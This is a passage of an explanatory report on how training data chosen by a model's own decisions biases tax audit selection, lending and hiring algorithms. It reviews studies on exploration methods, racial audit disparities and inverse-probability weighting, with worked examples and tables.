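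Some newer models use no audit results. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes models that search all current returns for unusual relationships between the lines of a return. This also avoids the feedback loop, but an unusual return may still be correct, and TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for checking whether these models worked better than the old methods. TIGTA recommended using audit results to refine the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing. If those results come from ordinary audits, the change could create the loop that DIF avoids.

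### One set of audits for two purposes

If the agency leaves ordinary audits out of the training data, it ignores most of what it finds, and random audits bring in little money. Henderson and colleagues, whose team included IRS staff, tested whether one set of audits could both collect tax and measure underpayment across the population.

Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a model that predicts the adjustment an audit of each return would produce. The agency audits some of the highest-scoring returns outright. It sorts the rest into groups with similar scores, draws a group at random with a preference for riskier ones, and then picks a return from that group at random. Every return keeps a known chance of selection:

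chance of an audit = m × πₕ / Nₕ

Here m is the number of audits left after the returns picked outright are set aside, πₕ is the probability of drawing group h, and Nₕ is the number of returns in that group. Because these chances are exact, inverse-probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate for the population.

Suppose an agency has 10,480 returns and can audit 600. It audits the top 480 outright and splits the other 10,000 into 1,000 riskier and 9,000 safer returns. It then audits 90 of the riskier returns and 30 of the safer ones, so each audit in the safer group represents 300 returns. If one of those audits turns up $10,000, the estimated average across all returns rises by $286, which is a lot when the true average is around $1,000.

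Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the random audits for 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each algorithm chose 600 returns a year and learned the results after a delay. Every algorithm chose at random for the first two years.

| How the algorithm chose audits | Tax found | Average error of population estimate | Standard deviation of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
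| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, tuned for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, tuned for steadier estimates | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| 10% random, with the model estimating the population | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling gave up $2.1 million, or about 5% of the revenue, though the confidence intervals overlap, so the true loss may be smaller or nil. It lost more in precision. Its estimates are right on average, but in a typical year they missed by more than the biased ones did. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise, was 34% for the version tuned for revenue, 21.5% for choosing the highest predictions and 10.5% for the model-based estimate with 10% random audits. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method because federal agencies need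 statistically valid estimates. More audits would also reduce the noise in its estimates, but might not remove the bias from the other methods.

Surprisingly, choosing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most money. The online-seller problem was apparently mild. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's errors and yearly changes in the returns caused some accidental exploration, but they warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. They also found that training on the random audits alone, as the IRS does with DIF, reduced revenue by $1.3 million to $6.2 million. Adding ordinary audits to the training data might therefore improve selection, but they caution that it could worsen biases unless the IRS corrects for how it chose those audits.

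The simulation assumed that every audit costs the same and ignored how audits affect future tax evasion. The IRS was incorporating results from this and related research into its selection methods, but would not use any of the paper's models directly.

### Unequal audit rates

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared audit rates for Black and other taxpayers using about 148 million returns for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated each person's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people.

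Elzayn and colleagues then calculated the audit gap in two ways. The first counts a person with a 30% probability of being Black as 0.3 of a Black taxpayer and 0.7 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if Black people are audited more than others with similar names and addresses. The second fits a straight line relating audits to the probability of being Black. This overstates the gap if people whose names and addresses suggest they are Black are audited more than others of the same race. The researchers checked about 2.5 million returns against North Carolina voter records that list race, and found both patterns. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

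The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. The IRS selects most of these audits automatically, without using race.

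### The same random audits with a different target

To test explanations other than unrepresentative training data, Elzayn and colleagues trained their own models on the National Research Program's random audits of credit claimants for 2010 to 2014. One model predicted total unpaid tax, and another predicted only how much people had overclaimed in refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. Both models were trained on the same returns and selected 1.45% of claimants, about the real audit rate. The researchers also ranked returns by the true amounts, as if the agency could predict perfectly.

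| Basis for selecting credit claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. Representative data did not prevent it, and perfect prediction would not have either, because ranking by true credit overclaims still selected Black claimants at almost twice the rate of others. Retraining on a new random sample each year would keep the model up to date, but it would reproduce the disparity as long as the target stayed the same.

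The two targets measure different mistakes. Credit overclaims often involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The random audits found this error on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the rules on unmarried couples contribute to this. Hidden business income can be much larger than any credit, and the claimants who hid the most were disproportionately non-Black.

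Prediction errors also affect the gap, which was 1.08 points with true credit overclaims but 1.75 points with predicted ones. One likely reason is that birth certificates, which the IRS uses to check claims, more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. Random sampling does not fix records that are less complete for one group.

The IRS's selection process is confidential, so the evidence that it aims at credit overclaims is indirect. Official documents describe its main program for these audits as a check on eligibility for credits, and the model with that target came close to the real audit rates. There are practical reasons to target overclaims. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* states that the credit's improper payment rate rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and that auditing a recipient takes only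 five hours on average.

Elzayn and colleagues put the cost of auditing a claimant with substantial business income at $369.70, against $23.09 for other claimants. Switching to total unpaid tax would raise the share of audits that go to claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, which would raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345. The average unpaid tax found per audit would also rise, from $5,952 to $10,164, but the agency would probably have to do fewer of these audits at first.

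Even random audits miss some unreported income. GAO reports that the IRS raises its estimate of underreported individual tax from $145 billion to $278 billion to account for what examiners fail to detect, and more than doubles the portion attributed to sole proprietors. If examiners also overlook business income among credit claimants, a model trained on their findings would underestimate the unpaid tax on those returns. The case for targeting total unpaid tax may then be stronger than the table suggests.

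### A smaller sample since 2016

The disparity study led Democratic lawmakers and academics to press the IRS to spend some of its new funding on the problem, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*. In 2023 the agency announced that it would study whether it could audit more business income by post, which would make it cheaper to change whom it audits. Congress has since cut the new funding from $79.4 billion to $37.6 billion, as TIGTA notes. Elzayn and colleagues' data end with 2018 returns, so they cannot show whether the disparity has since narrowed.

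The random sample that made their test possible had already shrunk, which the IRS attributes to declining resources.

| Tax year | Returns chosen at random | Returns chosen for likely high yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | 0 |
| 2006–2015 | about 14,000 a year | 0 |
| 2016 (certain credits only) | 3,400 | 0 |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | 0 |
| 2019 | 5,500 | 2,500 |
| 2020 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 2,500 |

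Since 2020 the IRS has used machine learning to draw the whole sample. It picks 1,500 returns at random from groups based partly on how much the returns might reveal about new kinds of noncompliance. In most years it adds 2,500 returns on which it expects a large adjustment. This approach resembles Henderson and colleagues' method, which picks some returns outright and others at random. All else being equal, reducing a random sample from 14,000 to 1,500 roughly triples the margin of error. The number of Earned Income Tax Credit returns in the sample fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500, so a repeat of Elzayn and colleagues' test would have far less data.

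The IRS is exploring whether data from ordinary audits can fill the gap in its estimates of unpaid tax. The estimates would then again rely on data that the agency's own models selected. Weighting cannot correct the resulting bias if an agency audits only the returns with the highest scores, because most returns then have no chance of being selected.

According to GAO's follow-up, the program was still running in August 2025, when officials finalised a memo on how they draw the annual sample. In May of that year, they had paused work on a process for validating the sampling models, citing competing priorities. They planned to publish a new estimate of unpaid tax in summer 2026.

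The IRS's capacity to audit a random sample in 2026 is less certain. In early 2025, the research unit that runs the sample lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). The IRS also lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and started about 30% fewer audits of individuals, The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reported. Audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, which makes it harder to spare examiners for audits that often find nothing.

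## Loans whose repayment is seen only if they are granted

A lender can find out whether an applicant would repay only by lending them money, whereas a tax agency can audit any return. LendingClub, an American online lender, granted 53,367 of the 390,644 loan applications from 2012 that *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses. Nearly half of the applicants had credit scores below the company's minimum of 660, and none of them got a loan, so inverse-probability weighting cannot make up for their missing repayment data. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem, known as selective labels, in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and wildlife conservation.

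In this section, bias means either the error in a lender's estimates for a group or the gap between groups' true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves.

### An estimate that never changes

Suppose a lender earns $200 from each borrower who repays and loses $800 on each who defaults, so it breaks even when 80% repay. In one group of applicants, 85% would repay. But the lender has made only 20 loans to this group and, by bad luck, six of those borrowers defaulted. Its model predicts a repayment rate of 70%, so the lender refuses everyone in the group.

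The next year, 1,000 people from the group apply and the lender refuses them all. When it retrains the model, it still has only the same 20 loans from the group, so the prediction stays at 70% and the error neither shrinks nor grows. If the model had been too optimistic, new loans would have corrected it, just as audits correct overestimates of unpaid tax.

Suppose the lender approves one in twenty of these applicants at random. It makes 50 loans, and 42 or 43 of the borrowers repay. Adding these results to the 20 old loans raises the estimated repayment rate to about 81%, just enough for the lender to approve the group from then on. The 50 loans also make a profit of about $2,500, but the lender could not have known that in advance. If the true repayment rate had been 70%, as the model estimated, 15 borrowers would have defaulted and the lender would have lost $5,000.

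### Refusals counted as failures

The error can grow if a company treats its refusals as evidence against the people it refused. A bank that blocks a suspected fraudster from opening an account never finds out whether the suspicion was right. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that fraud detection teams still commonly label blocked applications as fraud when they train the next model.

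They simulated this practice with more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank, retraining the model over time. They set the model to block 5% of honest applicants, and it seemed to do so on the bank's validation data, which contained the false labels. But the share of honest older applicants it actually blocked rose from 8% to 30%, and the share of honest younger applicants reached 15%. Setting a separate threshold for each age group did not solve the problem, because the thresholds relied on the same false labels.

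A lender that leaves refused applicants out of its data avoids false labels, but it tests its model only on people it has approved. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues simulated such a lender in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). A test on past borrowers suggested that 1.4% of newly approved applicants would default, but the true figure was 21%.

### Exploring just below the threshold

Approving refused applicants at random, whatever their score (a credit score, for example), means lending to some people who are almost certain to default. In *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2022) propose limiting this exploration to applicants whose scores fall within a limited range below the approval threshold. For each group, the lender keeps one estimate of how scores are distributed among people who would repay and another for people who would default. It then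 repeats the following steps.

1. Set the approval threshold that would lead to the fewest wrong decisions if the current estimates were right. The lender can add a fairness rule here.
2. Set a lower limit, below which nobody gets a loan.
3. Approve everyone above the threshold, and approve each applicant between the limit and the threshold with probability ε.
4. Once the outcomes are known, update the two distributions.
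5. Reduce ε, either on a fixed schedule or according to how far the observed errors differ from those that the estimates predicted.

The lower limit depends on a *reference point* in the defaulters' distribution, such as its 60th percentile. If F(x) is the estimated share of defaulters who score below x, the limit satisfies:

F(limit) = 2 × F(reference point) − F(threshold)

This makes the reference point the median of the estimated defaulters' scores between the limit and the threshold. Suppose the lender believes that defaulters' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50, and its threshold is 642, the 80th percentile. If the reference point is at the 60th percentile (613), the limit is at the 40th (587). If the reference point is at the 50th percentile, the limit falls to the 20th (558). A higher reference point therefore makes exploration safer by keeping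 it closer to the threshold.

To update its estimate, the lender moves the reference point to the median score of the borrowers in this range who defaulted. If the estimate was right, half of them will have scored below 613 and nothing changes. If defaulters' true mean score is 580, more than half will have scored below 613, and with a large batch of loans the reference point moves down to about 610. Later rounds continue the correction.

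The lender approves everyone above the threshold but only some people below it, so updating on every loan would over-represent high scorers. To correct this, Yang and colleagues include each loan above the threshold in the update only with probability ε, discarding data as the filter for police discoveries does. If ε is 10%, the update ignores about 90% of these loans.

### What the guarantee assumes

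Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores ends up overestimating the typical scores of both repayers and defaulters, because it doesn't see the low scorers in either category. If both estimates are one point too high, the threshold will be one point too high as well. Exploration without a lower limit corrects the estimates in the long run. So does bounded exploration, but only under stronger assumptions:

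- Each distribution has a single peak and a known shape, with only one unknown number, such as its mean.
- The exploration probability never reaches zero.
- The threshold always lies between the reference points for defaulters and repayers.

The assumption that the distribution's shape is known matters most, because the lender still has no data from below the lower limit and extends the expected curve to fill in that part. If low scorers in one group repay more often than the curve implies, the algorithm cannot detect this. The algorithm also does not estimate what share of each group would repay, although the threshold depends on it. It corrects errors about where repayers and defaulters fall on the scale, which differ somewhat from the error in the example of the 20 loans.

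A fairness rule can slow the correction. For example, a rule that equalises true positive rates may lower the threshold for a disadvantaged group. More of its members then get loans immediately, but the range for exploration narrows, and Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates for that group improve more slowly.

In simulations with bell-curve scores, bounded exploration corrected the initial errors more slowly than unbounded exploration. It led to more wrong decisions in total, but fewer costly approvals of applicants far below the threshold.

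Yang and colleagues also tested the algorithm on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They used 2.5% of the records to form a biased starting estimate and then fed in the rest gradually. The estimates moved close to the truth for white people and for lower-earning non-white people. For higher-earning non-white people, of whom there were only 1,080, the error shrank at first but disappeared only when the researchers added artificial records from the same distribution. On a dataset of credit scores, the algorithm corrected the estimates for both racial groups.

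These experiments show that the algorithm can work when the chosen curve fits the data reasonably well, but that the correction takes longest for small groups. The algorithm also requires combining several characteristics into a single score, which reduced performance on the Adult data by about 5%.

### Small loans as a cheaper test

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) extend the method in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*. In their pseudo-code, ε starts at 1, so the lender approves everyone above the lower limit in the first round. That could be expensive, so they consider offering the explored applicants a small loan instead of the full amount. Employers could similarly offer internships.

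A small loan costs the lender less when the borrower defaults, but it is a less reliable test, because some people who would default on a large loan can repay a small one. Let γ be the share of people who would repay a small loan among those who would default on a large one. Suppose the lender gives small loans to 200 applicants, of whom 100 would repay a large loan and 100 would not, and γ is 0.5. The lender will record a repayment rate of 75% (150 of 200), when the true rate for large loans is 50%. A higher γ means fewer defaults but less information about who would repay a large loan.

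Yang and colleagues compare the two options in a model with two stages, where the lender explores only in the first. They prove that, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, full-size loans bring the second-stage threshold closer to the best one. If the lender also explores everyone in the range, small loans have a lower total cost whenever:

(1 − N₂/N₁)(Ld − Mr) ≥ ℓ(1 − γ)d

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two stages, d is the share of applicants who would default, and r is the share who would repay. L is the loss on a full-size default, M is the loss from refusing a good borrower, and ℓ is the loss on a small default.

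This condition is restrictive. If approving everyone would cost more than refusing everyone, it can hold only when fewer people apply in the second stage than in the first, so a lender with a steady flow of applicants would not meet it. But in the paper's experiments on the Adult and credit score data, with 500 applicants in each stage and γ at 0.5, small loans still cost less overall. The advantage seems to extend beyond the cases the theorem covers.

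### A cap on bad loans

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit the cost of exploration more directly. The lender decides what share of its approved applicants may turn out to be bad borrowers, say 15%. It sorts applicants into types whose outcomes it has seen often enough and types it knows little about. For the familiar types, it uses its model under a stricter cap, such as 7.5%. It spends what remains of its allowance on approving some of the unfamiliar types:

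exploratory loans = ordinary loans × (overall cap − stricter cap) / (1 − overall cap)

With 850 ordinary loans, this allows 75 exploratory ones. Even if all 75 exploratory loans default, along with 7.5% of the other 850, about 139 of the 925 loans go bad, or 15%. A type of applicant becomes familiar once the lender has seen enough outcomes for it. The lender can also give a larger share of its exploratory loans to groups missing from its data.

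Keswani and colleagues tested this on a newer version of the Adult data with about 251,000 Californians, 93% of them white and 7% Black. To imitate a lender that had approved mostly safe applicants, the initial training data contained 90% of the high earners in the first batch and 10% of the low earners. Each good approval earned 200 and each bad one lost 500. The table shows averages over 40 rounds.

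| Method | Revenue per round (thousands) | Share of approvals that were bad | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model, trained on representative data | 75.7 | 14% | 12 points |
| Keswani and colleagues, no fairness rules | 71.5 | 15% | 8 points |
| Keswani and colleagues, fairness rules for all loans | 74.1 | 15% | 6 points |
| Fairness rule without deliberate exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 11 points |
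| Yang and colleagues | −14.7 | 35% | 12 points |

With fairness rules, Keswani and colleagues' method earned only 2% less than the ideal model. True positive rates rose over time for both Black and white applicants. The average gap between the two groups was half as large as with the ideal model, but this improvement is uncertain because the reported standard errors for the gap are 4 to 8 points. On a smaller set of German credit records, the method with all its fairness rules did about as well as a fairness rule without exploration. Its revenue was 8.8 thousand, compared with 8.7 thousand, and the gap between men and women was 6 points in both cases.

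Yang and colleagues' algorithm may have done poorly partly because it minimises the number of wrong decisions, counting a bad approval as no worse than a wrongful refusal. In this test, a bad approval cost two and a half times what a good one earned. But lenders care about that difference, and the result shows what can happen without a cap on losses.

Keswani and colleagues do not need to assume the shape of any distribution, but their guarantee requires the number of applicants in each round to grow with the number of distinct types. This may be unrealistic for a lender that records many characteristics. The guarantee also requires every type to have some chance of a loan, including the types that Yang and colleagues' lower limit would exclude.

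### Applicants who adapt to the model

Both methods assume that applicants do not change in response to the model. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study the case where applicants do change and the model labels most of its own training data. Applicants learn how the previous model made its decisions and improve whatever it rewarded, if the effort is worth it. These improvements actually make them more likely to be qualified. But the model gives everyone it accepts the label "qualified", including some who are not.

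Xie and Zhang illustrate this with ten cases. The training data start with four people, two of them qualified. Four new applicants then improve enough for the model to accept them all, so all four are labeled qualified, though only three are. A person labels two more cases and judges one of them qualified. Seven of the ten labels are now positive, so the next model accepts applicants more readily than the last.

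They prove that the acceptance rate rises with every round, and that the model eventually accepts everyone if human labels are scarce enough. The share of applicants who are actually qualified may fall, because people make less effort when approval is easier to get. In experiments with 100 human labels for every 2,000 model labels, acceptance rose and qualification fell on both artificial data and data modelled on German credit records.

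One remedy is to have the model sample its labels in proportion to its estimates, as with the photos of nurses. This stabilises the acceptance rate, but if the human labels are biased against one group, the gap between the groups stays the same. Xie and Zhang also consider sampling labels only for the favoured group, which lets acceptance rise for the other group. The gap closes and then reverses, so the decision-maker has to stop retraining once it has closed, which was at the fifth round in one simulation. This equality would be dubious for a lender, since acceptance rises partly because the model labels unqualified people as qualified.

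The setup seems to fit university admissions better than lending. A lender eventually sees which borrowers repay, and rising defaults would show that some of the model's labels were wrong. The risk is greatest for a lender that retrains before its loans fall due, or that uses its model to label the people it refused.

### Lenders that have approved applicants at random

Some lenders have tried exploration. Monedo, a financial technology company, randomly approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those the company approved in the usual way. The random sample also includes people whom Monedo would have approved anyway. If they made up 20% to 40% of the sample, in line with the company's usual approval rate, about 73% to 84% of the applicants it would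 normally have rejected must have fallen behind. Default rates this high are a strong argument for a lower limit or a cap.

Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test ways of training a model without exploration. When they ignored refused applicants, 23.9% of the applicants whom the new model would approve were bad borrowers. The share was 31.4% when they labelled every refused applicant as bad, 23.5% with inverse-probability weighting, and 22.1% with their own method, which labels only those refused applicants about whom a simple model is confident. Correcting the training data without new loans therefore helped only a little.

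Other lenders have randomized some approvals to study the effects of credit. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a scoring model that separates marginal applicants from clearly good and clearly bad ones, and approves the marginal ones with preset probabilities. This is close to bounded exploration, and one of its stated purposes is to help lenders refine their approval rules. In Nigeria, a digital lender approved some applicants at random regardless of their credit score.

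No public study appears to have followed such a lender through retraining to see whether bias between groups declined. The argument that exploration reduces bias in lending therefore rests on theory and simulations, several of which use census records instead of loan records.

Lenders can sometimes learn about refused applicants without deliberate exploration. A high-cost lender in the UK assigned applicants to loan examiners roughly at random. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues used this to estimate how profitable borderline applicants were. They found bias against immigrants and older people when they measured long-run profit, and attribute it to examiners being rewarded for a short-term outcome. As with tax audits, part of the bias came from the target, and more data would not remove that part.

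*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) examines whether people refused a mortgage kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved borrowers, defaults on these debts closely tracked mortgage defaults. The study found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority applicants. This method needs no extra lending, but it misses people whom every lender refuses.

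### Who bears the risk

When a lender explores by granting loans it would otherwise refuse, the resulting better decisions mostly benefit the lender and future applicants, while current borrowers share the risk. Those who repay benefit from the loan, but those who default may face debt collection and a lower credit score, which makes it harder to borrow again.

The algorithms above count only the lender's gains and losses. In the example of the 20 loans, the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. If each default also did $600 worth of harm to the borrower, and repaid loans brought borrowers no benefit, the loans would be worthwhile overall only at repayment rates above 87.5%, which is higher than the group's true rate of 85%.

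However, loans benefit many borrowers. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports that random approval in the Nigerian trial substantially increased people's well-being after an average of three months. This is evidence against assuming that people with low scores are better off without credit. But an average gain can hide serious harm to the minority who default, and some consequences of debt take longer than three months to appear.

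The risk also falls unevenly, because a group that the lender has wrongly refused for years will receive many of the exploratory loans and so suffer many of the resulting defaults. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm applies no fairness rule to exploration and could expand opportunities more for some groups than for others. Keswani and colleagues' fairness rule increases exploration among under-represented groups, which speeds up learning about them but also exposes more of their members to possible default.

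A lender could take on more of the risk itself, for example by keeping exploratory loans small or by not reporting defaults on them to credit bureaus. Not reporting defaults protects borrowers, but people who know that a default will not affect their credit record may be less likely to repay. The lender would then learn little about how they would treat an ordinary loan.

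## Job applicants chosen for what an employer could learn

An employer that rejects someone based on their CV never finds out how they would have done in an interview. This is another case of the selective labels problem, but exploration does less harm here than in lending. An interview takes a few hours of staff time, and an applicant who fails it is not left with a debt. The applicant who would otherwise have had that interview loses the most.

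In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested exploration on the hiring records of a Fortune 500 company. In this section, bias means the gap between a group's share of interviews and its share of applications.

### The firm and the two models

The records cover 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in data science and in financial, business and data analysis. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the first stage without meeting them. The firm hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. Black and Hispanic people made 13% of the applications and got fewer than 5% of the jobs.

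Li and colleagues built two models to replace the recruiters at this first stage. Both predict the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. The models started with data on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then worked through the 39,947 later applications in rounds of 100, choosing as many people as the recruiters had. After each round, the researchers added the outcomes they had for each model's choices to its training data and retrained it.

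Some commercial systems learn to imitate recruiters' decisions, and others count everyone who was not interviewed as a failure, as the fraud detection teams did with blocked applications. Both methods assume the recruiters were right, so Li and colleagues trained only on applicants whose outcomes were observed.

The first model is an ordinary one that picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. In Axios' *When robots are recruiters* (2020), Li said that this approach "works if you think history is complete". The model was not very accurate. Given one interviewee whom the firm hired and one whom it did not, the model ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

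The second model makes the same kind of prediction but adds a bonus for applicants unlike those it has learned from. This method is called *upper confidence bound* selection:

score = predicted chance of hire + α × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x lists the applicant's characteristics, x̄ is their average, and V measures how much they vary, summed over everyone in the training data. The bonus is large for someone who is far from average in ways that past interviewees rarely were. Li and colleagues set α at 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the upper end of that interval for the applicant's chance of being hired.

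Suppose the model records only whether an applicant went to a community college, and 100 of 2,500 past interviewees did. Anna, who did not, has a predicted chance of 30%, compared with 20% for Ben, who did.

| | Predicted chance | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 0.8 points | 30.8% |
| Ben | 20% | 19.2 points | 39.2% |

The ordinary model would rank Anna first, and the exploring model would rank Ben first. Suppose the firm then interviews 400 more people with Ben's background. The bonus for that background falls to 8.0 points, while Anna's rises slightly to 1.7. If the firm hired 20% of the 400, the prediction for Ben's background stays at 20%, and the next applicant like Ben scores 28.0%, behind one like Anna at 31.7%. If it hired 40% of them, the prediction rises to 36% and the next applicant like Ben scores 44.0%. The bonus gets people like Ben interviewed, and the results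 of those interviews then determine whether later applicants like him rank ahead of those like Anna.

### Who would have been interviewed

| Who chose | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 58.2% | 28.5% | 13.3% | – |
| Recruiters | 56.8% | 33.8% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 55.5% | 40.2% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with bonus | 42.6% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 27% |

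The ordinary model more than halved Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews, even though its developers retrained it after every round. The bonus raised that share to well above the 13.3% of applications that came from these groups. By the measure used here, they went from underrepresented to overrepresented, mostly because Asian applicants received a smaller share of interviews. The shares alone cannot show whether this is unfair, because that depends on how good the applicants were.

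The estimated hiring rates in the last column are the more surprising result. At those rates, filling 100 jobs would take about 1,000 interviews if recruiters chose the applicants, 370 if the exploring model did and 310 if the ordinary model did. Exploration seems to have lowered the hiring rate only slightly, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant when Li and colleagues followed it over time. But nobody interviewed most of the people the models chose, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have done, using three methods that each had a different weakness.

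### Comparing people the firm did interview

The simplest method uses only the 2,275 people interviewed in 2018 and 2019, whose outcomes are known. Li and colleagues trained a third model to imitate the recruiters, had each model rank these interviewees, and compared the models where their rankings disagreed. The firm hired 20% of the people whom the exploring model placed in the top quarter but the imitating model did not, and 6% in the reverse case. The exploring model also did slightly better than the ordinary one in the same kind of comparison (14% against 10%).

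These are real outcomes, but everyone in the comparison had already passed a recruiter's screening, so it can't show how well recruiters reject unsuitable applicants. If they do this well, a model choosing from all applications might select many people the recruiters were right to reject.

### Weighting the interviews

The figures of 32% and 27% come from inverse-probability weighting. Li and colleagues estimated the chance that a recruiter would interview each applicant. They then weighted each applicant whom both the model and the recruiters had chosen in inverse proportion to that chance, so that these applicants also represented similar ones whom the recruiters had rejected.

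The method's two assumptions look reasonable here. None of the applicants the models chose had an estimated chance of an interview near zero. Recruiters also had little information that is missing from the data, because they saw only what applicants had submitted online, and the firm's software had reduced most of that to standard fields. They did see some details that the models weren't given, such as a university's name rather than only its rank and region.

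Li and colleagues used the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters to test whether recruiters made good use of such details. Some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot promise that wasn't recorded in the data, applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. They did no better, and if anything did slightly worse.

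This is a good test of recruiters' judgement on average, but weaker evidence about their judgement of the rare kinds of applicant that the bonus favours. A recruiter who interviews one theatre graduate in twenty may have had a particular reason to pick that one, and such cases would barely affect an average over thousands of ordinary applications.

The weighted estimates also assume that each applicant's chance of being hired does not depend on who else gets an interview. The models account for the type of job, but a firm with one vacancy will hire one person however strong the shortlist is. If every interviewee had been as good as the models' choices, the firm would probably have raised its standards or held fewer interviews, so the estimated tripling of the hiring rate should not be taken literally.

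### Borderline applicants

The third method drops the assumption that the data contain everything relevant. It uses the same random assignment to estimate the hiring rate for borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. Suppose lenient recruiters interview 60 of every 1,000 applicants, of whom the firm hires 6, and strict recruiters interview 40 of every 1,000, of whom it hires 4. Because applicants were assigned to recruiters at random, the 20 extra interviews must account for the 2 extra hires, so the hiring rate for borderline applicants is 10%.

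Li and colleagues calculated this separately for applicants with high and low scores.

| Borderline applicants | Hired | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| High score, model with bonus | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Low score, model with bonus | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| High score, ordinary model | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Low score, ordinary model | 5.6% | 13.9% |

They conclude that following the exploring model in borderline cases would improve both hiring and diversity. The figures support this only weakly. The 2.2-point difference in hiring is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.9 points if the two groups are treated as independent. The difference in the Black and Hispanic share is also smaller than its standard error. The clearest result in the table is that the ordinary model gives low scores to borderline Black and Hispanic applicants.

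The method assumes that strict and lenient recruiters would rank applicants in much the same order, and Li and colleagues found that they roughly do. It also covers only borderline applicants, while the exploring model would select many applicants for interviews whom even a lenient recruiter would reject.

Together, the three methods provide strong evidence that both models would have outperformed the recruiters, because their results agree and they do not all depend on the same weak assumption. The size of the improvement is much less certain.

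### What counts as a good applicant

All three methods measure an applicant's quality by whether the firm hired them. If the firm's interviewers were prejudiced, the training data would treat their decisions as correct, and with exploration the model would learn to reproduce their prejudice more accurately. Similarly, a random sample in the tax audits could not correct for a badly chosen target.

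Li and colleagues looked at employees' later performance, but had ratings for only 180 and promotion records for 233. Employees whom the imitation recruiter scored higher were less likely to get a top rating. Those whom the exploring model scored higher were more likely to be promoted, but its scores had no clear relationship with ratings. All these employees had passed both the recruiters' screening and the interviews, so their records provide little evidence about the applicants whom only the models would have chosen.

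The firm's job offers are another possible measure of quality, since a candidate may turn a job down for unrelated reasons. Models trained to predict offers behaved much like the originals. Black and Hispanic applicants received less than 2% of interviews with the ordinary model and about 15% with the bonus.

### Learning from a replay

The test used past applications, so the models' choices did not affect who was interviewed. When a model selected an applicant whom the recruiters had rejected, there was no outcome to add to its training data. Recruiters interviewed about 6% of applicants. If their choices had been unrelated to the model's, outcomes would have been available for only about one in eighteen of the model's selections.

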